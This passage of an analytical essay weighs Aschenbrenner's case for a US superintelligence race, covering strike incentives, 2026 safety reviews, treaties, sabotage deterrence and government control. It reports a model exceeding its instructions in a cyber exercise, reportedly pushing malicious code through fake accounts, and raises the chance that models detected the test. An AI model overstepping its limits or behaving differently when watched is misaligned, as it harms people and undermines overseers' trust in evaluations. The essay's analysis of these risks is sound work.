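Aschenbrenner expects *q* and *D* to be enormous. But early in the explosion, when an attack would work best, leaders would be unsure whether the danger was real. By the time they were sure, the rival might have copied its model weights to other sites or built new defences, which would lower *s*. Against a nuclear power, *r* × *W* would be very large throughout.

The historical record fits this reasoning. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when it alone had the bomb, although some prominent people urged it to. It also considered striking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it. These cases suggest that a deliberate first strike is less likely than Aschenbrenner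 implies. They are weaker evidence against covert sabotage, which looks less risky, or against a strike by leaders who have days instead of years to decide.

### Safety tests in 2026

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

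Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied only on the company's internal report, assessing its argument without testing the models themselves. Still, their review supports this part of Aschenbrenner's case. If models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, an intelligence explosion would remove that protection.

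A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) resembles his scenario, except that it involved no theft. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions and affected real people and organisations, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have detected the test.

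AISI published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic published its analysis 80 days later. If AI had been progressing at ten times its normal speed, those 80 days would have brought more than two years of ordinary progress, and the experts would still have disagreed about the cause.

Even the warning signs of an intelligence explosion are hard to interpret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

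Competition also hinders outside checks. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, telling METR that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy protects a developer's lead but leaves fewer people able to spot mistakes.

American companies already make Aschenbrenner's argument about one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that it has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility and points to sacrifices the company has made for safety, including delaying Mythos. So a leading company will sometimes give up part of its lead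 to be cautious. But if every company believes safety requires being first, they all have a reason to hurry, and none keeps a lead large enough to allow for caution.

### Which dangers can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse share Aschenbrenner's premise that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, but they list additional dangers that solving alignment would not resolve. For example, whoever controls superintelligence might seize power, and governments might have to decide quickly what rights digital beings have or who owns resources in space.

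They also show why compressing events into less time would hurt decisions. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

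Forethought then asks which problems people could leave to an aligned superintelligence. The answer differs across Aschenbrenner's three pressures. Protecting the weights can't wait, because the theft he fears most would come before superintelligence exists. Aligning the first automated researchers can't wait either, because people would have to trust them before using them to align their successors. Defences against new weapons could partly wait, and Aschenbrenner proposes using a lead to have AI systems develop them. That makes the months just before the explosion more important than his emphasis on superintelligent weapons suggests.

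### If progress were slower

At twice normal speed, roughly the pace METR estimated for Anthropic in 2026, a six-month pause would give up one year of ordinary progress instead of five. It would still put a company with a two-month lead four months behind, but falling behind would matter less. Researchers could learn how a training method fails before the next, more powerful system arrived, and stolen weights would no longer set off a sudden intelligence explosion. A rival would also have less reason to strike before it lost the chance, because it would have time to try to catch up.

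The pressures could overlap even without an intelligence explosion. The Cold War combined an arms race, nuclear espionage and repeated fears of a surprise attack. A long contest could also be more dangerous in total than a short one. To use invented figures, a 2% chance of catastrophe every year for twenty years adds up to about 33%, which is higher than a 10% chance in a single year. But the long contest would be less volatile, and governments would have time to reduce the yearly risk.

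## What he wants governments to do, and what critics answer

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence well before any other country. Most of his proposals are ways to keep a lead over China or to use part of that lead for work on safety.

### Locking down the labs

Aschenbrenner starts with measures against theft that a company could adopt at once. People at quantitative trading firms told him that an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. He thinks only a few dozen people at a lab need the details of any one algorithmic breakthrough, so the lab could vet and closely monitor them.

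He doesn't expect this to stop a determined intelligence service. To protect model weights from China, he wants data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded as heavily as a military base. Researchers would work in rooms built for handling secrets, several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency would keep trying to break in to test the defences. A security expert estimated that even a crash programme by a private company would probably fail if China made the theft its top priority. Cutting China's chance of success below 10% would take something close to a government project.

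Some people object that strict security would slow American research. Aschenbrenner answers that a lab loses ground to its competitors if it alone accepts a 10% slowdown, but the country gains if every lab accepts it, because progress at 90% speed is worth more than progress that China copies immediately. This argument is persuasive if theft is the main way China catches up, but DeepSeek's R1 suggests theft may not be.

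He also wants the largest computing clusters built in the United States or close democratic allies, not in the Middle East, where some developers were rumoured to be planning them in 2024. Physical access makes model weights easier to steal, and a host government could seize the machines or threaten to. To power clusters in the United States, he favours burning more natural gas and loosening environmental review, even where this conflicts with climate commitments.

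### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner doubts that people can align a true superintelligence directly. He proposes aligning the first slightly superhuman systems, then having millions of copies of them work on aligning their successors. He wants labs to give this work a large share of their compute (in one passage, "a large majority") during the intelligence explosion. Before each further tenfold advance, labs would need to be very confident that their methods would still work.

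If the speed of research is proportional to compute, using half the compute for alignment for a year would shorten a country's lead by as much as a six-month stop, so only a country with a long lead could do this and stay ahead.

He also wants protection in case alignment fails. Labs could use as much compute to monitor the automated researchers as to run them, and remove biology and chemistry from the training data. They could put off training models by trial and error on long tasks, which might teach the models goals of their own. Armed forces could use weapons designed by a superintelligence without deploying the superintelligence itself. He admits that a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any of these defences, but thinks they would give people more time.

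### Why he rejects a pause, regulation and an early treaty

Aschenbrenner is willing to pause AI development for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, but he objects to an indefinite pause because he expects China to carry on and reach superintelligence first. He gives an indefinite pause only a few lines, even though it is the main alternative to his plan.

He thinks ordinary regulation might suit slower progress, when regulators can spend years developing tests and safety standards, but he compares managing an intelligence explosion to fighting a war.

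Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty banning superintelligence would be unstable, because a country that cheated for a few months might win a permanent advantage. Even a government that wanted to comply would have to worry that its rival was cheating. He compares such a ban to complete nuclear disarmament. If the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to keep no nuclear weapons, the first to build a few dozen could have dominated the other. When they cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little because the other could still retaliate.

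Aschenbrenner wants the United States to negotiate later, from a position of strength. It would first form a coalition with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. The coalition would then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up building their own and accepted safety rules. It would make China this offer, with a promise of non-interference, once it was clear that China couldn't win.

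By the time China knew it had lost, it would have no way to enforce the coalition's promise of non-interference, so a government that foresaw this might prefer to act earlier, while it still had some leverage. Great power also does not guarantee that other countries will comply. The United States had no equal in the 1990s, yet India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would give the coalition far more power than the United States had then, but that would also make the promise harder to trust.

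### Would cheating pay?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They conclude that these premises make a race self-defeating, because a rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack. Progress fast enough to give one country a decisive advantage would also, they argue, be the hardest to control.

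On their account, each government would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does.

Suppose a government thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival is keeping an agreement. Let *a* be what it gains by complying instead of cheating if the rival complies, and *b* what it loses by complying if the rival cheats. It should comply if

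*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

In Katzke and Futerman's example, *a* is 8 and *b* is 1, so an 11% chance that the rival is complying is enough. They therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

Aschenbrenner would put *b* much higher, because he thinks the country left behind could lose its freedom for good. If *b* is 50, the government needs to be 86% sure that its rival will hold back. If the government would rather win alone than have both sides hold back, *a* is negative and no amount of trust is enough. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a race between two countries might end in war or loss of control, which would be about as bad as being left behind, so *b* would be small again. The two sides disagree mainly about how much safer it is to race than to hold back alone, which depends heavily on how likely a hurried project is to lose control of its AI.

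In one of their examples, an American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement that cut the second figure to 5% would make holding back the better choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

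Inspectors would still have to detect cheating in time. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous new data centres, which would be visible by satellite. But in Aschenbrenner's scenario, most of the progress during the explosion comes from better algorithms running on chips the company already has, so satellite images would show no change. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing, perhaps from whistleblowers, outside auditors or monitoring devices built into the chips, and they might have only weeks to do it.

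Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strongest against a treaty signed after AI can do AI research. If governments stopped AI development earlier, a cheater would have more work left to do and inspectors would have more time to notice. He would answer that by the time governments take the danger seriously enough to sign, they will also see what they could win.

### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

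In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes and his doubts about voluntary moratoriums. They oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because they expect China to wreck it. They say satellites could easily spot the site, and China would not wait for the United States to dominate it or lose control of the technology.

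Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers can deter one another from making a bid for AI dominance, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that saw a rival making such a bid would start by spying on it. It could then secretly tamper with training to make the model worse, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They would rather leave data centres vulnerable, build them far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

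If the critics are right, a two-year lead over China would be hard to keep, because China would have more reason to attack as the lead grew. Aschenbrenner also expects attempts at sabotage. He wants the government to defend the data centres, and hopes that his proposed offer to share the benefits would reduce China's motive to attack.

Deterrence by sabotage also has weaknesses. Secret tampering can't deter a government that doesn't know about it, and an open missile strike on American soil could start a nuclear war. The attacker must also judge when an ordinary AI project has become a bid for dominance, which is hard because companies use similar data centres for both. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, argues that the scheme would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI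 Race* (2026), which cites his critique, warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

### The Project as a forecast and as a policy

Aschenbrenner says his main claim about The Project is a prediction that it will happen, whether or not people like it. He recalls that American officials did little about Covid in February 2020, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. A government committee gave Enrico Fermi just $6,000 at first, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. He expects alarming demonstrations of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, to cause a similar shift to large-scale government action.

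Aschenbrenner imagines the AI labs and cloud companies "voluntarily" joining the Project, a venture that would work for the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, so it need not mean nationalisation. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies would develop civilian uses later, as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

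He also argues that The Project should happen, because only a government could provide the security he wants and competing companies would find it hard to slow down together. He thinks a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He trusts the institutions that have restrained American power for centuries more than the special governance arrangements of AI labs, which he says "collapsed the first time they were tested".

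The forecast could come true even if the policy is bad. He expects the government to be late and clumsy, and isn't confident that it would handle the safety decisions well. He argues that if the government is going to take over anyway, it should start a couple of years early. That argument is weaker if The Project is avoidable, because starting early could then cause a takeover that would not otherwise have happened.

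### Who would control it

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American superintelligence could end the democracy it was meant to protect. The few people who controlled a system able to defeat every foreign army would have the same advantage over everyone else in the United States, which would make a coup far easier. A race would increase the danger, because The Project would have to work quickly and in secret.

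Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a private company would be worse, since nobody elected its chief executive. He says the government could already kill or subdue its citizens, but courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent it from doing so. He suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials, and expects the allied governments to act as a further check.

But he also explains how superintelligence could remove one of those restraints. In his chapter on dictatorship, he warns that robotic soldiers and police could obey a single leader perfectly, freeing that leader from the fear of a coup or an uprising. The same would be true in the United States. Generals can refuse an illegal order, but their refusal matters much less if machines can carry out the order without them.

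His argument shows that leaving superintelligence to one company is dangerous, but not that a government project would be safe. A safer project would need to divide control among several people and build AI systems that refused illegal orders from any of them. Katzke and Futerman think an acceptable system would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Agreeing on those principles and testing whether the system followed them would be hard in the middle of a race.

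### Could the forecast create the race?

Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied how the great powers responded to dangers to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. He found that they tended to fail when the issue became one of national survival, and did better when they treated it as a common threat.

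Critics argue that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he predicts. They say he presents China as the enemy when the common enemy should be uncontrolled superintelligence. They point to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. It failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not give up building its own while the Americans kept theirs. Nobody yet has superintelligence, so these critics think governments should negotiate now, before one of them gains the commanding lead Aschenbrenner wants.

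The history supports negotiating early, but it can't show how much the framing matters. Leaders may talk about national survival because they already distrust their rivals too much to cooperate. Protecting the ozone layer was also easier than giving up a weapon, since industry could find substitutes for the chemicals that damaged it.

A related worry is that the essay itself will prompt China to pursue AGI. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this risk in a podcast and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it. But Chinese leaders don't need to read it if they see Washington acting on his ideas. They don't automatically pursue every technology that might bring them power. After the scientist He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies, for example, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, a commission that advises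 Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The timing alone doesn't show that the essay influenced the recommendation.

Aschenbrenner's best answer to the charge that his essay creates a race is that Chinese leaders would notice AI anyway once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it and automating software engineering. By 2026 they had almost certainly noticed both. The charge therefore applies more to what governments do next than to the essay.

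Other critics want governments to treat particular uses of AI as security threats, rather than all AI progress. They favour keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, tightening controls on AI tools for biology, and discouraging companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. The United States could restrict chip exports and still negotiate with China. Aschenbrenner would call these steps too slow for an intelligence explosion lasting a year. They would not prevent one, but most would still be useful if it came, and they don't require anyone to win a race first.

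### What Washington has done so far

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine leading AI models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

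In September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Aschenbrenner was right that the government would get involved, partly through agreements that are voluntary in name only. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models also shows how quickly the government can overrule a leading company. But the labs have not merged. They still compete, and their own executives decide what to train and how to use it.

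Controls on release also do not cover the stage that worries him most. In his scenario, a company starts the intelligence explosion by running unreleased models inside its own data centres, so the danger could grow for months before there was anything to release. Outside audits could help if the auditors examine how companies use AI in their own research.

He expected The Project by 2027 or 2028, so his forecast has not yet failed. By December 2026, the United States had something closer to the licensing and safety standards that he dismissed in 2024 as "a category error".
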